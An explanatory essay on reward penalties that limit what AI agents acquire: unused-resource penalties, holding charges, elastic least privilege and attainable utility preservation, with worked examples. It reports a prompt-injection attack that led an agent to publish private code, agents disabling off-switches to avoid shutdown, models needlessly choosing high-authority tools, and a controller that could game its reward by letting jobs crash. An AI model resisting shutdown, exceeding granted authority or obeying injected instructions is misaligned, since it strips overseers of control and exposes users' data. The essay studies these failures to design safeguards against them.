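# Penalties on Unused Resources Compared with Attainable Utility Preservation and Other Impact Measures

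## How a penalty can restrain what an agent acquires

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. It may run code, call other programs or spend from a budget, and along the way it can acquire resources such as a rented computer, a password or a copy of someone's data. Designers often steer an agent with a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing, and they can discourage a behaviour by subtracting a penalty from that number. Two families of penalty can limit how much an agent acquires. The first applies to resources that the agent acquired and never used. The second, which came out of research on low-impact agents, applies when an agent becomes more able to achieve goals in general, or changes which states the world can still reach. The two often discourage the same conduct, but they differ when an agent uses everything it acquires. Such an agent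 receives no penalty for unused resources, but it may still receive a large one for what those resources enabled it to do.

### Why extra resources help with almost any goal

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Although the goal mentions neither money nor computers, more of both means more games won, and nothing in the goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, had already made the general claim that an agent can better achieve almost any goal with more space, time, energy and matter. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals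 have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

Even an agent with a modest goal has a reason to acquire more resources. An agent told to add up one column of figures could use a second computer to check the sum and a third to check the second. Each check helps less than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using another computer, each is still worth making.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a small mathematical model of why an agent acquires resources. The agent acts in a universe of separate regions and owns a pool of resources, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Extra resources never remove an available action, so they cannot make the agent's best plan worse, and they improve it whenever the best conceivable plan includes a step that needs them. The agent will therefore enlarge its pool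 whenever it can do so without a lasting loss of resources, as when it builds a solar panel that later returns the energy used to build it. It will do this even in a region where nothing that happens affects its goal, unless the goal contains a specific reason to hold back. A penalty on acquisition is such a reason, which the designer adds because the task itself did not supply one.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by averaging the best result an agent could get over many different reward functions. Suppose each state of a tiny world carries a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state collects 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one collects 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.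 With three states to choose from, it would collect 3/4. Having more options therefore raises the reward an agent can expect, even before its reward function is known. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, which are common where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. These results concern optimal behaviour in an idealized model, and trained systems need not behave optimally.

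Money, energy and computing power are the clearest case, because they add to an agent's options whatever its goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that if one situation gives an agent more options in every direction than another, an ideally rational agent with randomly drawn goals will almost surely choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. But Tarsney also points out that real choices are rarely like this. Most open some possibilities and close others, and then ranking the options by power requires knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney adds that even assuming generic resources help with *any* end takes "quite a bit of idealization".

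Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection, which distinguishes the claim that a resource would help with a goal from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with a guarantee of getting away, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. This objection has force against arguments that predict catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise accept that whether resources gain instrumental value depends on the system and the constraints it works under.

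A penalty can be justified without showing that catastrophe is likely, though, as long as a surplus sometimes helps the agent and nothing in its reward weighs against taking it. Thorstad's scruples about banks are, in effect, a term that weighs against the money. An agent trained on task reward alone may or may not have learned anything similar, and a penalty is one way to add such a term deliberately.

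### Why designers want less

Developers already tell AI models in writing to limit what they acquire. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, an assistant may not make accumulating computing power, data or credentials a goal of its own. OpenAI also lists acquiring resources, hacking and creating sub-agents among the high-risk activities that are off limits unless the assistant's instructions explicitly authorize them. The assistant must work within an agreed scope, which might be a record of the permitted tools, a maximum cost and a latest finishing time. OpenAI compares this to the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

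Such rules are useful partly because an idle machine costs money, and a credential the agent did not need can still do damage when the agent makes a mistake. They also help when designers leave something out of the reward. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because its designers never thought to penalize that. Designers cannot list every such side effect in advance. They can correct a reward after they see what went wrong, but by then a factory robot may have broken an expensive piece of equipment. If a misspecified goal leads an agent to gather resources, it leaves less for the people who wanted something else done. A general penalty offers some protection against whatever the designers forgot. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the hope that "change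 little" might be easier to teach an agent than the full range of human values.

A cap on resources is simpler than a penalty, and it works well if someone knows beforehand how much the task needs. A penalty lets the designer leave that judgement to the agent, which takes more when the benefit outweighs the penalty, but the designer must then express "more than the task calls for" as a number.

### States, actions and values

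Most work on such penalties uses one model, the Markov decision process. For example, a robot stands in a lobby with a parcel for an office. The short way to the office is through a locked door, and a master key hangs on a hook beside it. The robot can take the key and deliver the parcel through the door on its second step, or walk round the building and deliver it on its fourth.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "in the lobby, without the key". An *action* moves the agent from one state to the next. What happens next may be partly random, but it depends only on the current state and action. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one step. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here it is 10 for the step that delivers the parcel and 0 for every other step.

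The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine tenths as much, and after two steps for 81 hundredths. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *value* of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the largest total of discounted reward that any policy can collect from there. The *Q-value* of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is what the agent can collect if it takes that action now and follows the best policy afterwards. When chance plays no part,

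$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. With chance, $V^*(s')$ becomes an average over the possible next states.

For the robot in the lobby, taking the key has a Q-value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and setting off round the building has a Q-value of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. The no-op has a Q-value of $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, which is higher than that of the long route because a robot that waits one step can still take the key on the next, and the Q-value assumes it will. This matters for attainable utility preservation, which compares what an agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after a no-op.

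### Subtracting the penalty

Nearly all the penalties in this field enter the reward in the same way:

$$R_{\text{penalized}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, P(s,a).$$

$P$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$, the *penalty weight*, sets how many units of task reward one unit of penalty costs. Suppose $P$ is 1 for taking the master key and 0 for everything else. The Q-values in the lobby are then:

| Action | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
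|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Walk round | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| No-op | 8.1 | 7.2 | 6.56 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the robot still takes the key and scores one point less. At $\lambda = 2$ it walks round the building instead. The switch comes at $\lambda = 1.71$ because the shortcut adds 1.71 to the robot's score before the penalty. The penalty function is the same in both columns, so a designer who has defined $P$ perfectly may still see no change in behaviour, or too much. Too much change is possible because few real tasks have an alternative that, like the walk, incurs no penalty. If both routes were penalised, a large enough $\lambda$ would make delivery score worse than doing nothing, and the robot would never leave the lobby.

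### What to charge for

The penalty on the master key is crude because it applies to taking the key at all, even though the robot uses the key for the task it was sent to do. To improve the penalty, a designer would first have to decide what is objectionable about taking the key.

Perhaps the penalty should apply to resources an agent holds without using. Under this unused-resource penalty, a robot that takes one key and opens the door with it incurs no penalty, while a robot that takes three keys and uses one is penalized for the other two. We can only tell which keys went unused once the task is over or some deadline has passed.

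A penalty might instead apply to what the robot has become able to do. If the robot picks up a master key to a building, a penalty on ability covers its access to every room, whether or not it enters them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) takes this approach. Turner describes it as rewarding an agent for its task while penalizing it for any change in its ability to complete a range of other tasks, called auxiliary goals. The penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains, so a robot that wrecked its own wheels would also be penalized.

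The designer may instead care about *what the robot has changed in the world*. A robot that takes the key can undo most of the change by putting it back on its hook, but one that breaks down the door makes a change that is harder to undo, even though it acquires nothing. Relative reachability penalizes this kind of change. The agent is penalized for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be from a comparison state, called the baseline.

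AUP and relative reachability are both impact measures, which quantify how much an action changes the world or what the agent can achieve in it. Naiff and Goel observe that both are defined from the agent's own point of view, since relative reachability depends on which states *this agent* could still reach. The two therefore differ less sharply than the example of the door and the key suggests. A measure can also be based more directly on the state of the world. One proposal they review would track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of a stock exchange, and compare each with the level expected if the agent had done nothing.

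Developers' written rules mix these concerns. OpenAI forbids accumulation for its own sake, counts the expansion of permissions as a side effect, and asks for special care over anything irreversible. A person reading the rules can consider all three together, but a penalty has to quantify each one it covers, and a formula that measures one can miss the others entirely.

### The dataset, the machines and the archive

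We can compare the penalties using one example. An agent is told to process a dataset. It can rent up to ten machines, and it has access to an archive that it shares with other people. It could rent one machine and work slowly, or rent all ten and leave some idle. It could also keep all ten busy. There would then be no unused machine to penalize, but the agent would still control ten machines that could do many other things for as long as the rental lasts. Finally, it could rent one machine, use it fully, and delete part of the archive to make room for its output. It would then have acquired very little, but the other users would permanently lose their files if there were no backup.

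## Penalizing resources that are acquired and left unused

If the agent with the dataset rents ten machines and runs seven of them, an unused-resource penalty lowers its reward on account of the other three. To compute the penalty, the designer lists the types of resource that matter, such as machines and archive passwords. At the end of the task, the designer counts how many units of each type $i$ the agent acquired, $a_i$, and how many it used, $u_i$. The agent then loses

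$$\lambda \sum_i w_i \max(a_i - u_i,\ 0).$$

$\lambda$ is the penalty weight, and $w_i$ is how much one unused unit of type $i$ matters compared with the other types. Suppose a machine has weight 1 and an archive password has weight 4. An agent that leaves three machines idle and obtains one password it never enters loses $\lambda(3+4) = 7\lambda$. The maximum stops any term from becoming negative. Without it, an agent that ran two machines of its own as well as the rented ones could offset part of the penalty for the unused password.

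### Idle time and early release

A count at the end of the task misses a good deal about time. Suppose the agent rents ten machines for eight hours, runs all ten during the first hour and only one after that. Every machine has done some work, so the penalty is zero. A variant that charges for idle time would add up the unused units in each hour:

$$\lambda \sum_t \sum_i w_i\,(h_{i,t} - u_{i,t}),$$

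where $h_{i,t}$ is the number of units the agent holds in hour $t$ and $u_{i,t}$ is how many of those it is using. Nine machines stand idle for seven hours, so the agent now loses $63\lambda$. It could have avoided the whole loss by returning nine machines after the first hour.

The end-of-task count gives the agent no reason to return unused machines early. A machine that the agent rented but didn't need adds one unit of penalty whether the agent returns it at once or keeps it until the deadline. A designer who wants to keep the simple count can instead refund a fraction $c$ of the penalty for each unused unit that the agent returns before the deadline. With $c = 1$, the agent can take all ten machines, wait to see how many it needs, and return the rest at the last moment without penalty. With $c$ above 1, it would gain from repeatedly renting and returning machines. If the refund shrinks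 steadily over time, so that returning a machine a quarter of the way through the task refunds three quarters of its penalty, then a machine that never runs incurs the same penalty as it would under an idle-time charge.

*RLVP* (2026), which sets out criteria for designing penalties for trained agents, recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action and checking that the credit is hard to game. It also recommends penalizing concrete actions that a program can verify. Leaving a machine idle does not fit this recommendation well because there is no action to record. Returning a machine is easier to verify, which is one reason to prefer the variants that reward it.

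Engineers have already trained narrow controllers with penalties of this kind. *KIS-S* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller that decides how many copies of a service to run on a computing cluster. Its reward rises with use of the graphics processors and falls when responses are slow or when more copies are running than demand requires. This controller decides only how much to acquire, because users' requests determine how much is used, whereas a general agent like the one with the dataset decides both.

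### Three similar charges

A *flat acquisition charge* applies to everything the agent acquires, used or not. A *holding charge* applies to everything the agent holds, for as long as it holds it. For example, in the benchmark in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a controller pays one cent per copy of a service per time step, however busy the copy is. A *need-based limit* penalizes only resources beyond an amount that someone judged sufficient beforehand. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses this kind of limit in training. It sets a reviewed allowance of authority for each task and penalizes only the excess.

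Suppose a reviewer has judged that four machines are enough for the dataset. The amounts below are unweighted and measured in machines, except the holding charge, which is in machine-hours.

| What the agent does | Unused-resource penalty | Flat acquisition charge | Holding charge | Need-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents 4 for 2 hours and runs all 4 throughout | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Rents 4 for 10 hours and runs all 4 throughout | 0 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
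| Rents 4 for 2 hours and runs only 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Rents 10 for 2 hours and runs all 10 throughout | 0 | 10 | 20 | 6 |

An agent that rents four machines and keeps them busy incurs a flat charge and a holding charge but no unused-resource penalty. Only the holding charge depends on how long it keeps the machines. The need-based limit and the unused-resource penalty can each apply without the other. Between these two, an agent that stays within its allowance but leaves one machine idle incurs only the unused-resource penalty, while one that takes ten machines and runs them all is penalized only for exceeding the limit.

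A need-based limit requires someone to work out the need in advance, which can be hard. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes an agent's plan, computes the smallest set of permissions that covers it, and blocks everything else. This enforces a need-based limit from outside the agent, without a penalty. When language models were asked to pick the smallest set instead, proprietary models reached 70 to 83% optimality and open-source models 20 to 34%. Even an exact calculation takes the plan as given, so an agent with a wasteful plan would appear to need more. The unused-resource penalty doesn't require a forecast because it is based on what the agent actually used.

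### The argument for charging only the unused part

The case for the penalty can be set out in four steps:

1. Useful tasks often require an agent to acquire things.
2. A charge on everything it acquires therefore discourages useful work.
3. What it acquired and did not use is the part that the task gave it no reason to take.
4. So the designer should charge for that part alone.

Useful tasks often require acquiring resources. The parcel robot could walk round the building without the master key, but an agent asked to repair a program needs permission to change the code. For some tasks, the designer can hand over everything the agent needs at the start, so the agent doesn't have to acquire anything and no penalty is necessary.

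A penalty on all acquisition discourages useful work only when the work adds less reward than the penalty subtracts. If the penalty is 4.5 per rented machine, the agent still rents a machine that adds 10 to its reward, but not one that adds 3. Whether that is a fault depends on why the designer wanted a penalty. Renting a machine costs money even when the machine is busy, and a designer worried about how much an agent controls may accept losing some useful work to keep that amount small. The argument against penalizing all acquisition also assumes that only unused resources do harm.

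Most of the difficulty comes from the claim that the task gave the agent no reason to take what it did not use, and from the unstated assumption that the task did give it a reason to take what it used. The claim can be wrong because a spare machine can be worth having even if nothing breaks. The assumption can be wrong because an agent can use things it did not need.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) illustrate unnecessary use with an experiment. They gave eight language models 544 tasks, each with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary tools and three carried much more authority, such as one that rewrites a staff database directly instead of filing the usual form. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.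 Without any guidance, one of the models, Qwen3.5-397B, called a high-authority tool in 77.2% of the tasks, though none of those calls was necessary. If calling a tool counts as acquiring its authority, the model acquired that authority and used it in the same step, so an unused-resource penalty would have been zero every time.

A similar problem arises with computing time. In one test in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents repairing software without internet access often kept retrying installations that could not succeed. They produced substantially more output than agents with a connection, but their measured share of waste was lower because the judge considered many of the retries reasonable when the agents made them. A meter that records only whether a machine is busy would count even the unreasonable retries as use.

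Using a resource also doesn't reduce an agent's power. An agent that keeps ten machines busy can switch them to another task a minute later. Under the end-of-task count, an archive password that the agent has entered once incurs no penalty, though it still opens the archive. So the argument supports the penalty as a remedy for waste. It would support the penalty as a limit on power only if agents with a lot of power usually left much of it unused. That may often be true of permissions, which tend to come in large bundles, but it does not follow from the definition.

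### How large a reserve the agent keeps

A penalty on unused resources might seem to forbid any reserve. It doesn't, as the *newsvendor model* from the theory of inventories makes clear. A newsvendor must order the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come, and loses money both on unsold papers and on customers sent away. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, give the standard solution. If each leftover item costs $h$ and each unit of unmet demand costs $p$, the best order is the smallest quantity $Q$ for which

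$$\Pr(\text{demand} \le Q) \ \ge\ \frac{p}{p+h}.$$

Suppose the dataset will keep between 1 and 10 machines busy, with each number equally likely, and the agent must rent before it finds out. Each machine it uses adds 10 to its reward, and each unused machine costs it 7.5. The agent should keep adding machines as long as the next one is worth more than it costs on average. It will use the $q$-th machine only if the demand is at least $q$, which has probability $(11-q)/10$, and will leave it idle with probability $(q-1)/10$. The $q$-th machine therefore adds

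$$10 \cdot \frac{11-q}{10} - 7.5 \cdot \frac{q-1}{10} = 11.75 - 1.75q.$$

The sixth machine adds 1.25 and the seventh would subtract 0.5, so the agent rents six. The formula from Rossi and colleagues gives the same answer, since $10/(10+7.5)$ is about 0.57 and six is the smallest number of machines that covers at least 57% of cases. If demand is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the agent has 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 idle machines, respectively. Each of these demands has a probability of one tenth, so the agent expects 1.5 idle machines.

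With a flat charge of 7.5 per machine rented, the agent pays for the $q$-th machine whether or not it uses it, and the machine adds

$$10 \cdot \frac{11-q}{10} - 7.5 = 3.5 - q.$$

The third machine adds 0.5 and the fourth would subtract 0.5, so the agent rents three. In the newsvendor model, a missing machine now costs only $10 - 7.5 = 2.5$ and an idle one still costs 7.5, so the critical ratio is $2.5/(2.5+7.5) = 0.25$.

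| Charge | Machines rented | Expected in use | Expected idle | Expected value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 55 |
| 7.5 per unused machine | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 45 |
| 7.5 per machine rented | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 27 |

The table makes the unused-resource penalty look slightly better than it is, because a flat charge at the same rate is much heavier. A flat charge of 4.5 would also make the agent rent six machines. A designer who knew the odds could get the same behaviour from either charge by adjusting the rate. The choice of charge matters when the designer sets the rate badly or uses one rate for many tasks. At a rate of 20, an agent under the flat charge rents nothing and the work does not get done, while an agent under the unused-resource penalty still rents four machines. However high the rate, an agent under the unused-resource penalty will rent at least one machine,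 because it is certain to use the first.

The calculation also works for rare emergencies if the reward accounts for them. Suppose the task needs a backup machine one time in a hundred, and failing without one reduces the agent's reward by 1,000. The backup is worth 10 on average and its expected penalty is about 7.4, so the agent rents it and incurs the penalty 99 times out of 100. But if the designers left this loss out of the reward, the penalty gives the agent a reason to drop the backup, which worsens the kind of omission that a general penalty is supposed to soften.

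Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, faced the reserve problem when they trained a controller that adjusts how much memory a computing job may use. If the job needs more than its limit, it crashes and loses all its work. The reward therefore peaks when the limit is 15% above what the job is using. It declines gradually as more memory sits idle and much more steeply as the reserve runs out. They also had to suspend the efficiency reward until the job started working. Before then, almost all its memory is idle, and a controller penalized for that would cut the limit just before the job needed it. They ended a training run at any crash during active work, because otherwise the controller could have cut memory, let the job crash, and then collected the efficiency reward.

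They tested the controller on 100 runs, logging the limits it chose without applying them. It would have reclaimed 31.6% of the spare memory, and in one run its limit would have been too low. A version with a heavier penalty for early cuts would have reclaimed only 9.6%, but its limits would never have been too low. The limits recommended by a standard tool would have been too low in 30 of the runs. So a penalty on unused resources can work in training, at least when the controller has a single resource to manage and the designers know how harmful a shortage is.

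A language model that is only given a description of the penalty may respond less precisely. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B on the newsvendor problem over many rounds. Like people, the models tended to order too little when the best order was large and too much when it was small, even when they were given the formula. GPT-4o came close to the best orders, while GPT-4 strayed up to 70% further from them than people did. These are old models, and current ones may well do better. If the bias remains, it would hardly matter when the best number to rent is six machines, which is close to the average demand of 5.5, but an agent that should rent three because of a flat charge would probably rent too many.

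### Tasks that can use everything

The newsvendor's agent stops at six machines because it might not need the seventh. If it could always find a use for another machine, it would never have to stop.

Suppose that each extra unit the agent uses adds at least a little to its reward, and that the agent can use anything it acquires. Putting idle units to use would then raise its task reward and reduce its penalty, so the best plan leaves nothing idle and the penalty is zero. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. The agent keeps acquiring resources until none are left or some other disadvantage outweighs the added reward.

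Omohundro's chess robot has an open-ended task, since it can spend any amount of computing power on looking further ahead. So does an agent that adds up a column of figures and uses each new computer to check the others, as long as its reward keeps rising with its confidence in the answer. Processing a dataset is open-ended if the agent has to be as accurate as possible, but not if it only has to finish. A designer can give such tasks a stopping point by capping the reward, for instance by giving full reward for any answer that is right to two decimal places. The agent would then gain nothing from further checks, and an extra computer left idle would bring only a penalty. The agent might still invent work to keep the computer busy, which is called make-work.

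This limitation is serious because the penalty fails to restrain agents with open-ended goals, for which instrumental convergence is most worrying.

### Elastic least privilege

The closest published proposal for AI agents concerns permissions. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa observe that agents usually hold far more authority than they use. They cite one company's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a survey of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had excessive privileges. Figures like these are the best evidence for basing penalties on use, because if most excess authority goes unused, penalizing the unused part addresses most of the problem.

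The main example is a coding assistant that a user asks to summarize the open issues (reported problems) in one code repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. This extra access is dangerous because the assistant may read text written by an attacker. In a reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private code and publish it. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, but then the agent has to ask for more when the next task needs them, and people soon stop reading the requests. One company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests.

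Parkinson and colleagues call for an ongoing penalty on authority that an agent holds but does not use, and a way for the agent to give that authority back. They want the penalty for holding authority to be visible to the *planner*, the part of the agent that chooses its actions. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. In their example, leases last at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each lease draws on a budget that refills at a steady rate, and the agent can release a permission early to stop the draw immediately. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all permissions above the baseline.

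The budget falls at the rate

$$\rho_t = s_t \sum_{g} h_g\, w(x_g),$$

where the sum runs over every permission $g$ that the agent holds above its baseline. The weight $w(x_g)$ reflects how powerful the permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has recently made many requests. The multiplier $s_t$ depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a means of sending data out or changing something outside. With one of the three, $s_t$ is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

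The proposal asks for a penalty on unused authority, but its formula penalizes elevated authority at the same rate whether or not the agent uses it. A table in the paper accordingly lists the charge as one on elevated authority held, per minute. The "idle cost" shown to the planner is the part of this charge that comes from permissions it is not using. The formula also differs from an unused-resource penalty because it exempts baseline permissions, even if the agent never uses them. Use does matter in a slower review process, which suggests removing baseline permissions that have gone unused for some time.

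Suppose an agent has to fix a program that fails to build, and it has already read untrusted text. It reads the code for six minutes at a charge of 1.5 units a minute, then requests write access, which raises the rate to 14. It releases both permissions six minutes later, so the total charge is $6 \times 1.5 + 6 \times 14 = 93$ units. If it had taken both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, the charge would have been $20 \times 12 = 240$ units. An unused-resource penalty counted at the end would be zero in both cases, because the agent used both permissions. An idle-time charge would penalize the second plan for the about 14 minutes in which the agent had write access but was not writing.

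There is good reason to charge for authority in use. In another example, an attacker's instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository after another so that it can collect their contents. An unused-resource penalty would not apply, because the agent is using that access. Under the holding charge, the rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget runs out after the agent has held eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The rule against the forbidden combination, rather than the budget, stops the agent from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues also prove that, over any period, the total authority an agent holds above its baseline, measured as power multiplied by minutes, cannot exceed the initial budget plus whatever is added by refilling or by the owner. The proof relies on every extra permission drawing on the budget. If only idle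 permissions did, an agent could hold extra permissions without limit by keeping them in use.

The holding charge can also fail to discourage an agent from keeping a resource it doesn't use. The budget in the example refills at 5 units a minute until it is full. Permission to read one repository's code uses only 1.5 units a minute, so an agent could renew that permission every hour, never use it, and still have a full budget. It is uncertain whether the agent would give up the permission, since, according to the proposal, a planner has no inherent reason to save its budget.

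The proposal contains no experiments, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative. It lists as an open question whether agents would change their behaviour when they can see what authority costs. The experiment with high-authority tools gives a partial answer. Labelling each tool with its privilege cost, from 1 to 10, cut the rate at which Qwen3.5-397B used a high-authority tool before trying all the ordinary ones from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model often used one afterwards, and the share of tasks in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool lowered that share to 39.3%. The labels only gave the models information. The experiment did not block calls to high-authority tools or charge for them, and it did not include a budget, a lease or any way to release authority.

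## Attainable utility preservation

An unused-resource penalty depends on what an agent did with the things it acquired, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) depends on what the agent *could* do with them. Using a machine or a password therefore does not lower the AUP penalty. Turner introduced AUP in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which counts both losses and gains in an agent's abilities as impact. For example, an agent that turns a planet into paperclips can no longer do much else with the planet, and an agent that invents a powerful general-purpose algorithm becomes better at almost everything. Making one paperclip, or tuning an algorithm for one job, changes the agent's abilities far less.

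### The formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the standard definition. Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which serve only as measuring instruments. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|.$$

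Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now and then devoted itself entirely to auxiliary goal $i$. The size of this sum is arbitrary, since doubling every auxiliary reward would double it. The designer therefore divides by a scale, which can be the total the agent could collect after a no-op if the auxiliary rewards are all positive:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

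Suppose the parcel robot is in the lobby, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and has two auxiliary goals. The first gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends in a locked storeroom that the master key opens, and the second gives the same reward for each step in the lobby. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10. If the robot takes the key now, it can enter the storeroom on the next step and start receiving the reward on the step after that, so the storeroom goal is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If it waits a step before taking the key, that goal is worth 7.29. The lobby goal is worth 10 in every case below.

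| Action | Storeroom value after the action | Storeroom value after a no-op | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key, which will stay on its hook | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0.81 ÷ 17.29 = 0.05 |
| Take the key just before a caretaker locks it away for good | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 ÷ 10 = 0.81 |
| Drop the key down a drain | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 ÷ 17.29 = 0.42 |

Taking a key that will still be there in a moment incurs a very small penalty, because a robot that waits is delayed by only one step. The penalty is large when the action determines whether the robot will ever have the key.

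The penalty applies when the robot's abilities change. Afterwards, the robot can hold the key indefinitely without further penalty, whether or not it enters the storeroom. If it puts the key back, its storeroom value drops from 8.1 to 7.29 and it incurs a second penalty. So this form of AUP discourages returning a resource, which the idle-time charge encouraged.

### How the agent learns

Turner and colleagues train the agent by Q-learning, a method that fills in a table of Q-values by trial and error. The agent keeps one table for each auxiliary goal and another for the penalized reward. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, the program does four things:

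1. For each auxiliary goal, it computes a fresh estimate, $R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$. This is the auxiliary reward for the step plus the discounted value of the best next action.
2. It moves the table's entry for $Q_i(s,a)$ towards that estimate by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate.
3. It reads the penalty and the scale off the auxiliary tables and computes $R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)$.
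4. It updates the remaining table in the same way, with $R_{\text{AUP}}$ as the reward.

Each step of experience improves the estimates for every auxiliary goal, including goals the agent has never pursued. The early penalties are wrong because the auxiliary tables are still wrong, but the paper proves that the whole process converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning. In the experiments, the agent acted at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed the table for the penalized reward for another 2,000.

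### Why gains count as well as losses

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for gaining ability as well as losing it, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose people are about to shut an agent down because they gave it the wrong goal. Once off, it can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch would leave its attainable utility much higher than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this increase, but a penalty on changes in either direction would be large. *Towards a New Impact Measure* points out that the same rule penalizes an agent for shutting itself down when it would otherwise have stayed on.

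This is also why the penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent uses what it gains. Each $Q_i$ is a maximum over everything the agent could do next, and an agent that has escaped shutdown is out of its designers' control whatever it does afterward. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to gains that are harmless or even wanted. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compared penalties on losses alone with penalties on both losses and gains, and warns that penalizing both can do more to stop an agent from making desirable changes.

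The formula measures the agent's abilities, although people presumably care about their own abilities. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said this was partly for convenience, because designers know which actions a robot can take, but listing everything a person can do is very hard. The robot's abilities are a reasonable stand-in for people's abilities as long as people can redirect the robot, because they can then ask it to do whatever it still can. Turner did not expect AUP to stop an agent from manipulating people, except where manipulation was a means of gaining power.

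### The five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small worlds of square cells in which the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. In four of the worlds the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal cell, and each world contains one side effect that the reward does not mention:

- In *Options*, the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can never get it out.
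- In *Damage*, a person paces across the direct route, and the agent can bump into them.
- In *Correction*, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The best outcome is for the agent to accept shutdown and never reach the goal.
- In *Offset*, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It should not then put the vase back to be destroyed.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

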